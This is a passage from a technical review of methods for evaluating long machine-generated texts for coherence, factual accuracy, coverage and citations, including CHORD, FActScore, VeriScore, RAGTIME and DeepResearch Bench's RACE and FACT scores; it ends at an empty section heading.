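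To compare metrics with different scales, the researchers repeatedly scored one sample of undamaged human text against another. They expressed each result as z, the number of standard deviations above the average of those scores. A metric detects a kind of damage if its z is reliably higher for the damage than for the heaviest paraphrase. The table shows z for five of the nine kinds of damage, each at its most severe. The last three methods use Qwen3.5-27B.

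| Method | Contradiction | Cause reversed | Topic drift | Sentences reordered | Words shuffled | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 1.4 |
| MAUVE, GPT-2 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 27.3 |
| MAUVE, ELECTRA | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 72.5 | 2.5 |
| Model judge, 0–10 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 40.0 | 0.3 |
| G-Eval | 9.9 | 5.2 | 18.8 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 0.6 |
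| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 79.7 | 358 | 740 | 6.0 |

MAUVE with GPT-2 responded almost equally to contradictions (z = 27.6) and to the control, harmless paraphrases (z = 27.3), so its high z for contradictions does not show that it detects them. Shuffled words barely affected it. Perplexity responded to shuffled words and, more weakly, to reordered sentences, but it did not separate contradictions from paraphrases either.

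CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage at full strength. Across all levels of severity, it detected 38 of 40 conditions, and its misses included the mildest reversals of cause. The language model that edited the passages belongs to the same family as the one inside CHORD, which might have helped it detect the damage. When Liu and colleagues repeated the language-model edits with a model from another company, CHORD detected 11 of those 12 conditions, compared with 10 with the original model.

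Most of the improvement over MAUVE comes from the vectors. MAUVE's method of comparing clusters also detected all nine kinds of damage when it used CHORD's vectors, while CHORD's formula detected only three with vectors from GPT-2. The prompt also requires a capable model, because with GPT-2 it often made the metric respond more to paraphrases than to damage.

The two model judges also detected all nine kinds of damage. Liu and colleagues stress that CHORD's responses were much larger, but the judges' grades hardly changed for paraphrases, so they also clearly separated damaged texts from paraphrased ones. A judge can also grade each passage, which CHORD can't do. But the researchers compared only average grades over whole collections, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would detect a contradiction in a single passage.

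Contradictions also differ from paraphrases in changing what a passage claims, so CHORD may partly be responding to altered meaning, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. One of their sample edits turns "You may opt out at any time" into "You may opt in at any time", which could be coherent in many contexts. A stricter control would change a fact everywhere it appears, leaving the passage false but consistent.

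CHORD also did well on real systems. The text generator SEDD got a better MAUVE score than GPT-2-large (0.89 to 0.77), despite producing passages such as "She's popular and she's popular". CHORD placed GPT-2-large much closer to human writing, with a score of 0.20 against SEDD's 0.57 (lower is better). In a small blind comparison, annotators preferred human text to SEDD's in 80% of judgments and to GPT-2-large's in 45%.

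Liu and colleagues also rescored the texts from Pillutla and colleagues' human study, using only the 256 tokens that the crowdworkers read. CHORD's ranking of the eight systems correlated at 0.98 with the workers' ranking on which texts made sense. MAUVE's correlation with the workers' ranking was −0.19 when computed with GPT-2 and 0.93 with ELECTRA. Plain perplexity reached 0.88, so the eight systems must have been fairly easy to rank.

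### Why CHORD cannot grade one report

CHORD gives one score to a whole collection of texts. If a fraction f of a large collection is damaged and the rest resembles the human texts, MMD² is f² times what it would be if every text were damaged. One incoherent report among 500 would therefore produce 1/250,000 of that value, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between samples.

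Scoring a single report doesn't show whether it is coherent, because the formula would measure how far the report is from a typical human text, and a coherent report in an unusual format might be further away than a muddled one in the usual format. The tests also used passages of at most 512 tokens, too short to include both the summary and the annex of a ten-page report. An agency with hundreds of old situation reports could use CHORD to compare two versions of its system, section by section, but not to decide whether a single report is fit to send.

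### Counting contradictions in long stories

Checking a single long text requires a method that finds particular contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one for fiction in *Lost in Stories*. They gave language models 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and had another model, o4-mini, check the results. The checker extracts passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and records the two quotations with an explanation. It looks for 19 types of error, including conflicting dates, changed names and characters who forget what they know.

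Longer stories have more room for mistakes, so the researchers calculate a consistency error density for each story:

errors per 10,000 words = number of errors ÷ (number of words ÷ 10,000)

Two contradictions in an 8,000-word story give a density of 2.5 per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density over its stories. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about 9,050 words long and GPT-4o's about 1,240, so GPT-5 scored 0.113 and GPT-4o scored 0.711. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, and the worst model, LongAlign-13B, scored 3.664.

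These figures depend on the checker. Li and colleagues tested it on 200 stories with five planted errors each. It found 550 of the 1,000 errors, and 88% of the errors it reported matched planted ones. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). They are a weak baseline, because they were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days.

The checker probably misses many real contradictions, but it may also report some that don't exist. In the test, 72 of its reports matched no planted contradiction. That is 0.36 per story, four times the rate of all its reports for GPT-5's stories. Some of the 72 may have been real contradictions that nobody planted. Either way, small differences between the best models are unreliable.

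Much of the method could carry over to reports. Mismatched numbers, names, dates and places matter at least as much in a situation report as in a novel, and errors of fact and timeline were the most common in the stories. STORM made this kind of error with the age of Taylor Hawkins's sister. Conflicting dates in the stories were separated on average by 30% of the text, or about 3,000 words in a 10,000-word story. A checker that reads one section at a time would miss many of these conflicts.

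Other categories, such as forgotten magical abilities and abandoned subplots, don't apply to reports. Reports also contain conflicts that are not mistakes. A death toll of 12 on Monday and 15 on Wednesday is an update, and two agencies may publish different estimates on the same day. The story checker doesn't separate deliberate contradictions, such as a plot twist, from accidental ones. A version for reports would have to compare the date and source of each figure before counting a conflict. It would also need its own test, since Li and colleagues studied only fiction.

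### Consistent and false

A flood report that gives the same wrong death toll throughout can have an error density of 0, because checking one part of a text against another can't reveal a mistake that every part repeats. A real contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, but a text without contradictions can still contain any number of false statements.

Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, and one of their experiments shows that detecting false statements requires something outside the text to check them against. They put a source passage into the prompt with an answer to a question about it, then changed one fact in the answer. CHORD's z was 259 for wrong numbers, 112 for wrong names and 381 for reversed negations, compared with −0.4 for correct rewordings. This tests only grounding, meaning whether the answer agrees with the passage.

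Correcting a false report can make it less coherent. If the summary and annex both wrongly give a toll of 120, and an editor corrects only the summary to 12, the report becomes more accurate, but a contradiction checker now detects an inconsistency that wasn't there before.

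## LongFact: checking a long answer claim by claim

Since 2023, the usual way to check a report against outside evidence has been to split the text into short claims and look each one up. In principle, the resulting score falls if a death toll is wrong but isn't affected by rewording.

### FActScore: biographies against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, call a short statement with one piece of information an atomic fact. "The flood killed 12 people and displaced 3000 families" contains two. The score for a text is simple:

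FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts

A model's score is the average over all the texts it wrote, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues score facts instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

The FActScore paper tested three systems on biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers divided the biographies into facts, and others labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography.

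Irrelevant facts counted against a system even if they were true. By the paper's figures, about 16% of PerplexityAI's facts were irrelevant and 12% unsupported, so more than half of its lost points were for irrelevant facts.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also had language models judge each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each of the three systems tested, the best automatic version came within two points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but it tended to approve unsupported ones, which inflated its overall scores. The smaller model made more mistakes, but it both approved unsupported facts and rejected supported ones, so its errors largely cancelled out.

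### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, took the method beyond biographies. Their LongFact is a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, asking for long answers about particular objects and concepts. Their checker, SAFE, works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It killed 12 people" becomes "The Riverton flood killed 12 people".
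3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It searches Google for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. It labels the claim as supported or not.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with the human labels from the FActScore study and found that the two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76. The human annotators had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some disagreements probably reflect different evidence rather than carelessness. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) also object in *VERISCORE* that a test on biographies provides little evidence of how SAFE handles other kinds of text.

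Precision alone favours a system that writes little. In Min and colleagues' tests, the smallest versions of the models Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40%, although Alpaca stated 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46. F1@K adds a form of recall to correct for this. With S supported claims out of N, and K as the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

precision = S ÷ N

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

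F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If no claims are supported, F1@K is 0. Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, so its precision is 0.80. If K is 32, recall is 1 and F1@K is 0.89. If K is 80, recall is 0.50 and F1@K is 0.62. The table adds a longer answer with 40 more claims, half of them supported.

| Answer | Precision | F1@K, K = 32 | F1@K, K = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
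| 40 supported, 10 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 60 supported, 30 unsupported | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The choice of K determines which answer scores higher. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K), and adding claims raises the score whenever the supported share of the new claims exceeds half the current score. For the first answer at K = 80, that threshold is 31%, so a system could improve its score by adding guesses that are wrong two times out of three.

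Nobody knows the right K for a given question. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 32 for LongFact prompts and 11 for everyday requests to ChatGPT. K therefore depends on which models are tested, and adding a few wordy ones can lower the other models' scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an earlier version 56.0, a difference they attribute to the newer one writing 9 sentences per answer instead of 16.

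### VeriScore: only claims that someone could check

SAFE and FActScore try to extract every statement in a text, including ones that no search could settle. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one sentence about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Such splitting inflates the score because it adds several trivially true claims to one doubtful one.

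The metric VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. The model reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. GPT-4's answers yielded about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories. The rest of the procedure resembles SAFE's. The software enters each claim into Google, and a model judges the claim from up to ten results.

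Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of judgments. The setup somewhat favored VeriScore, because annotators had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. To save money, the researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of that content. But they report that the check also discards verifiable claims, so it isn't clear that including it would have helped.

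VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, but sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than the median number of all claims. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the name and formula are the same. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore to make a faster metric.

### What a share of supported claims leaves out

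These scores treat every claim as equally important. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version of FActScore built on open models, lists this among the method's assumptions. If a flood report makes 50 claims and gets only the death toll wrong, its precision is 0.98, the same as if its only error were a misspelled minister's name. Some radiology metrics address this by rating how serious each error is, but that requires agreement about what matters, which is harder to reach for a general report.

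Splitting can also lose the links between claims. Suppose a report says that a dam failed because nobody had inspected it since 2019. A checker that extracts "the dam failed" and "nobody had inspected the dam since 2019" may find both true and never test the "because", so a false link can pass. In STORM's articles, unjustified links of this kind were the most common fault among unsupported sentences. VeriScore allows longer claims to preserve these links, but evidence for those claims is harder to find. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a text says that a championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Search results can easily confirm the win and the reputation but are less likely to connect the two explicitly, so the checker may reject a true link.

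"Unsupported" is also a much weaker verdict than "false". Song and colleagues' annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 impossible to settle. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", so even if it made no errors, the evidence would contradict only 6% of the claims with that label. A flood report with many details from village officials could score badly because few websites mention the village.

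The evidence may also be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said the film *Kick* had won its director various debut awards, while a Wikipedia table listed only one. A checker that retrieved only the article's sentence would mark the false claim as supported.

Like QAFactEval, FActScore doesn't detect omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are nearly all correct. It explains how she was removed from the line of succession, but not how she returned to it and became queen. F1@K wouldn't help much here because it counts supported claims without checking for any particular one, so a few more facts about her childhood would raise recall just as well as the missing ones.

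### Two attempts to find what is missing

To identify an omission, a metric needs a list of what the text should have said. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, derive that list from a set of background documents, which they assume contain all the key information. Their score is the share of relevant statements from the documents that the answer covers. They tried three ways of computing it:

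- The first splits the answer and the documents into statements, discards irrelevant ones, and asks a model whether each statement follows from another. With 50 statements in the answer and 200 in the documents, this takes 59,800 comparisons.
- The second generates questions from all the texts, answers them separately from the report and from each document, and compares the answers. It resembles QAFactEval, except that questions also come from the documents, so it can detect omissions.
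- The third gives a model everything in one prompt and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it misses.

The researchers tested the three methods on two datasets in which the background documents contradict each other and some answers give only one side. The labels imply limits on each answer's score but don't give an exact value. For example, a one-sided answer should not count as complete. With the best model for each method, the single prompt satisfied these limits in 85% of cases and the question method in 81%. The statement-by-statement method did worse than both with every model. The researchers also read 50 outputs per method and found the lists of covered and missing statements fully correct in 88% of cases for the single prompt, 66% for the question method and 48% for the statement-by-statement method.

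The single prompt was also more sensitive to the choice of model, and on the dataset with longer documents it sometimes failed to match statements of the same fact in different words. Leaving out one side of a contradiction is a rather special kind of omission, so these results may not carry over to a report that omits the water supply. Dejl and colleagues also point out a risk in treating the documents as the standard. If one of them contains a rumour, a careful report that leaves it out loses points.

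*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) instead compares a generated answer with a reference answer. It splits both into facts and looks for generated facts that share words with each reference fact. A language model then checks whether these candidates, alone or together, state the reference fact. If they don't, the software searches again using embeddings and repeats the check. The word search takes little compute and finds the obvious matches, while the embedding search can find paraphrases. In the paper's example, the reference credits the film *8½* to Federico Fellini, and the generated answer calls him "Il Maestro". The final check should also reject false matches, such as between Ingmar Bergman and a "Bergman Jr." who makes films today.

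The table shows F1 scores for deciding whether an answer covers a reference fact. For QAMPARI and RoMQA, whose answers are lists of names with supporting evidence, the word-matching method checks for the exact name. For ExpertQA, whose answers are paragraphs, it checks for long shared strings.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
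| LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall with Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Matching exact names works fairly well on lists, which is consistent with using entity recall as a secondary check. It finds almost nothing in paragraphs. LongRecall is the best method on all three datasets, but its F1 of 0.55 on ExpertQA is not good. The Qwen version found only 44% of the covered facts on that dataset, so it would mark more than half the facts in a complete report as missing.

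The correct answers in this test came from another language model, Llama 3.3. The researchers had compared its labels with their own on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets and found close agreement (kappas of 0.87 and 0.82). People tended to accept looser matches than models did. For example, when a description of the town of Pittston left out its county, the human annotators still counted it as a match, but the models did not.

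The two studies seem to disagree about single prompts, which ranked first in one and did poorly in the other. The studies used different models, and Ardestani and colleagues asked for a harder output, a mapping from every reference fact to the generated facts that cover it. Gemini often matched a reference fact to itself, which is more an error in following the task than in judging coverage. The safest reading is that one prompt can be enough when the texts are short and the model is good, but someone has to check the lists it produces before trusting the total.

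### RAGTIME: assessors write the list

A person can also decide what a report should contain. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, describes a contest within TREC, a long-standing series of evaluations by the US standards institute NIST. Systems had to write an English report from about four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request explained who wanted the report and why, because an archaeologist and a tourist need different facts about Machu Picchu.

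The assessors read the documents that the systems had cited or retrieved and noted useful facts. They then asked which broad questions a good report for this reader would answer, and turned the relevant facts into nuggets, which here are short questions with accepted answers. For a flood report, a nugget might be "How many people did the flood kill?" with the answer "12". Any accepted answer earns full credit. The two main scores are:

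nugget coverage = nuggets that the report answers in a properly cited sentence ÷ all nuggets

sentence support = sentences that every cited document fully supports ÷ all sentences

Each request had 16 nuggets on average. In a trial run, language models wrote the nuggets from passages that the assessors highlighted, and produced 146 per request. A report that answers the 16 questions an assessor considers important could cover a small fraction of the longer list, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing who made the list and how selective they were.

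Each request had two length limits, 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) and 10,000 characters. People assessed the short reports. Assessing the long ones by hand would have cost too much, so the organisers had a model, Llama 3 70B, judge them using the assessors' nuggets. They also ran the same judge on the short reports for comparison. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Coverage, short, human | Coverage, short, model | Coverage, long, model | Support, short, human | Support, short, model | Support, long, model |
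|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| las_ag_round_robin | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| cru-ablR | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| IDACCS_extract | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| genaius-question | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Nearly every system covered more nuggets when allowed to write a longer report. Lawrie and colleagues suggest that longer reports are also more likely to contain invented material, but their results are mixed. Support fell for somewhat more than half of the systems and rose for others, including two in the table. Several systems also used far less than the 10,000 characters allowed, so the comparison is partly between short reports and slightly longer ones.

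Scores depended more on whether people or the model judged the reports than on the reports' length. On short reports, the assessors found that no system covered more than 23% of the nuggets, while the model scored several near 50%. The two rankings agreed moderately (Kendall's τ of 0.62 on the F1 of coverage and support), but some systems ranked very differently. By F1, genaius-question ranked 40th of 47 multilingual entries on short reports when people judged them, 15th when the model did, and second on long reports.

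The human scores include some model judgments. Because of an accident in distributing the work, assessors judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. It was so strict that the effect was almost the same as marking every missing pair as unsupported. This also lowers coverage, since a nugget counts only if its sentence has proper support. The accident may explain some of the gap between people and the model judge.

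### Seven edits that should not matter

Longer sources also make it harder for automated tools to check whether a document supports a sentence. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of these tools: BARTScore, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and two versions of SummaC. SummaC and AlignScore use models trained to tell whether one text follows from another, and MiniCheck is a small model trained for fact-checking. The summaries covered science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers, with sources averaging between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

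GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways meant to leave it equally faithful to its source. It paraphrased the summary, simplified it, swapped in synonyms, used a narrower vocabulary, condensed it, rephrased statements as equivalent negatives, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. A steady metric should give nearly the same score after each edit. The table shows average scores for the court judgments, where scores changed most.

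| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Simplified | Paraphrased | Condensed | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
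| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, over a quarter of their original scores, and nearly halved BARTScore. A narrower vocabulary had little effect except on BARTScore, which fell to 0.10. On the other two kinds of source, paraphrasing changed no metric's average by more than 0.04, though rises for some summaries and falls for others can cancel out in an average.

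Negation changed scores the most, cutting MiniCheck and UniEval scores by more than half on the judgments. Mujahid and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise equivalent statements, but the edit in their published example reverses the meaning. The original summary says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited one says that they "do not learn from observations". An automatic check found contradictions with the original in 54% to 68% of the sentences in negated summaries, compared with at most 5% for any other edit. The researchers argue that such sentences can still add up to the same overall meaning, but nobody checked them by hand. If many of the negated summaries were false, MiniCheck and UniEval correctly gave them lower scores, and AlignScore, which barely changed on the computer science summaries (0.21 to 0.20), missed the errors.

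The inserted sentences are also an unfair test of steadiness. These metrics average over a summary's sentences, and a sentence copied from the source is fully supported, so adding one should raise the average. The court summaries had only about four sentences each, so one added sentence has a large effect.

The clearest evidence of a problem comes from paraphrasing, synonyms and condensing, mostly on legal text and mostly for BARTScore, AlignScore and SummaC. MiniCheck and UniEval look steadier, but the study has no human ratings of the summaries, so it can't show whether their scores are also accurate.

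The amount of source text a metric uses can affect its scores more than any of these edits. For long documents, the software finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and scores the summary sentence against only those. Scored this way, the original court summaries averaged 0.36 on AlignScore. Adding one neighbouring sentence on each side raised the average to 0.52, and adding two raised it to 0.64. Two teams could therefore use the same metric on the same summaries and report averages that differ by almost a factor of two.

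## Deep-research reports: what judges and citation checks catch

Deep-research systems answer a question by searching the web over several rounds and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offered one by mid-2025. Few of these reports have a human-written reference to compare against, so developers usually use a model judge to grade them against a rubric and check the citations separately. A citation check uses only the pages the report cites, whereas SAFE and VeriScore search the web for evidence.

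### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds checklists to these tasks, and *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) uses the benchmark's scores to compare a new system with commercial ones.

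The benchmark has two scores. RACE measures the quality of the report:

1. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights.
2. The judge writes criteria for each of the four, to suit the task, and gives each criterion a weight.
3. The judge reads the report together with a comparison report on the same task, and grades both on every criterion.
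4. The software adds up the weighted grades for each report and calculates a relative score:

RACE = 100 × report's total ÷ (report's total + comparison report's total)

A tie gives 50. If the report's total is 6 and the comparison's is 8, the score is 42.9, so a total that is a quarter lower reduces the score by only about 7 points. Du and colleagues added the comparison because the judge tended to give every report a high grade when it read them one at a time. Google's Gemini Deep Research generated the comparison reports.

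FACT measures the citations:

1. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement with the address of the page it cites.
2. It merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page.
3. The software downloads the page, and the model decides whether the text supports the statement.

citation accuracy = supported statements ÷ all cited statements

effective citations = supported statements ÷ number of tasks

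Citation accuracy is another name for citation precision. FACT doesn't measure citation recall, because it ignores statements without a citation. A report with 50 factual statements that cites pages for only 10 of them, all correctly, gets 100% for citation accuracy.

The table shows five of the 16 systems tested in 2025.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
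| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of all 16 systems, though it made few citations. It also had the lowest RACE score because the judge rated its reports as thin. Gemini scored nearly the same as the comparison reports, which is unsurprising because the same product generated them.

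RACE agreed with experts on which of two reports was better 71% of the time, compared with 59% for a judge that simply graded each report. But neither RACE nor FACT uses evidence beyond the report, the comparison report and the cited pages.

### An accurate citation for a false claim

FACT can count a citation as accurate even when the claim is false, because it checks whether the cited page supports the claim. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what such checks miss, gives the example of a report that says drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles and cites a page that gives this rule. FACT accepts the citation, but modern cars with synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes.

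A citation check can also pass an outdated claim if the cited page was correct when it was written. In early January 2025, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had until January 19 to sell the app's US business or face a ban. By December 2025, several extensions had moved the deadline to January 23, 2026. A report written that month could give the old date, cite an article from a year earlier, and pass.

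Some cited pages are poorly suited to the subject. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A model judge then rated 761,495 citations on whether the answer reflected the page and whether that type of page suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, may be suitable for a cooking question but not a medical one. The answers misrepresented 31% of the cited pages, and 27% of the pages were an unsuitable type.

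A citation check alone would rank Claude Haiku far ahead of GPT-5, because Claude Haiku misrepresented 12% of its citations and GPT-5 misrepresented 42%. The check would miss that Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable page 30% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5. The suitability rating is crude because it depends on the type of page, so an outdated government page can pass and a careful blog post can fail.

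A system can also cite its sources accurately but miss important ones. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) therefore reports both how many of the expected sources a system found and how well its citations support its claims.

### Fifteen false claims with matching pages

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested FACT on claims like the one about engine oil. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a page that supported it. They then put together batches of 15 claims, raising the share of false ones from none to all, and entered them directly into FACT and DREAM's own factuality check.

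As the share of false claims rose, DREAM's score fell almost linearly, while FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false.

FACT's result was nearly inevitable, because the researchers had picked pages that matched the claims. It was also correct, since FACT checks whether pages support claims, and these pages did. DREAM's result is more informative, but many of the false claims were easy to catch. They include a flat Earth, staged Moon landings and the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, which are all debunked on many web pages. An error in a real report is more likely to concern something like the output of a particular factory, for which a search may find one page or none.

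Some of the "false" claims are also debatable. One is only that electric cars *may* increase emissions. Another, from a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The researchers treat this as contradicting a recent estimate that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. But the 2019 figure is a share of bitcoin transactions, while the recent one is a share of volume across all cryptocurrencies in a different year. A good report might give both figures and explain the difference.

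### Reports that were one or two years old

In the second experiment, which used whole reports, a deep-research system wrote three on each of 20 questions whose answers change over time. The first report could use information up to December 2025. The search tool excluded anything published after the start of January 2025 for the second, and after the start of January 2024 for the third. DREAM scored the reports on key-information coverage, the share of essential facts that a report contains. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, compiles the list of facts by searching the web.

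| Latest information | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM key-information coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.02 | 50.54 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 50.04 | 48.78 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 44.81 | 41.68 | 22.34 |

Going back to January 2025 did not lower the reports' RACE comprehensiveness score, but it lowered their DREAM score by 44%. Going back to January 2024 lowered the two scores by 10% and 72%, respectively.

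Two odd results distort the RACE averages. On the US government's bitcoin reserve, the older reports scored 79 and 83, compared with 48 for the current one. On Sudan's civil war, the oldest report scored zero. Counting the questions on which an older report outscored the current one is more informative than comparing averages. RACE comprehensiveness was higher for the January 2025 report than for the current one on 10 of the 20 questions, so it picked out the better report no more often than chance. DREAM scores were wrongly higher for the January report on only two questions.

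The TikTok question shows how this happens. One RACE criterion is whether the report gives the deadline for the sale and explains how extensions work, so a report with the old deadline can satisfy it. DREAM's list checks for the date January 23, 2026, and for a mention of the deal that ByteDance signed in mid-December 2025. The January 2025 report scored higher than the current one on RACE comprehensiveness (51.7 to 48.6) but much lower on DREAM (50.0 to 95.8).

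RACE's formula makes drops in a report's total look smaller than they are. If the comparison report's total stays the same, a drop in RACE score from 50 to 44.8 means the report's own total fell by about 19%, which is still far less than 72%.

DREAM's lists go out of date too. One item on the TikTok list is whether the report conveys that about a month remains before the deadline, which was true only in late December 2025. A team that reused the list in February would mark down an up-to-date report.

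A third experiment compared ten sound reports with versions that read just as smoothly but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims or selective evidence. The flaws lowered RACE scores by about 9% on average and DREAM's reasoning score by about 40%. Several of the flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones on RACE, which a difference in scale between the two metrics can't explain.

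### How DREAM looks for evidence against a claim

DREAM's evaluator can search the web, like the system that wrote the report. Before receiving a report, its agent researches the question and lists the essential facts. It also writes questions about reasoning, each with a plan for what to find in the report, what to look up elsewhere and how to compare the two. The agent later follows these plans and deducts points for logical gaps and ignored counter-evidence.

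The factuality check doesn't depend on the report's citations:

1. A model extracts the 30 most important factual claims, using today's date to interpret words such as "current".
2. It writes neutral search queries. For a claim that inflation has dropped to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, since a search for the claim itself would favour pages that repeat it.
3. It goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
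4. It labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

If 12 claims are supported, 4 partially supported, 4 contradicted and 10 unverifiable, the score is 14/20, or 0.70. The 10 unverifiable claims don't count, so the score would be the same if the system had invented all of them. VeriScore has the opposite problem, because it counts unverifiable claims as unsupported.

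Ben Avraham and colleagues also ran DREAM on three open-source systems. Smolagents had the highest factuality score, 58 out of 100, but cited hardly anything and scored 5 for citations. LangChain's system had the highest citation score, 16, and the lowest factuality score, 45. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, but choosing among these by citation score would have meant picking the least accurate one.

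### What a judge needs to see

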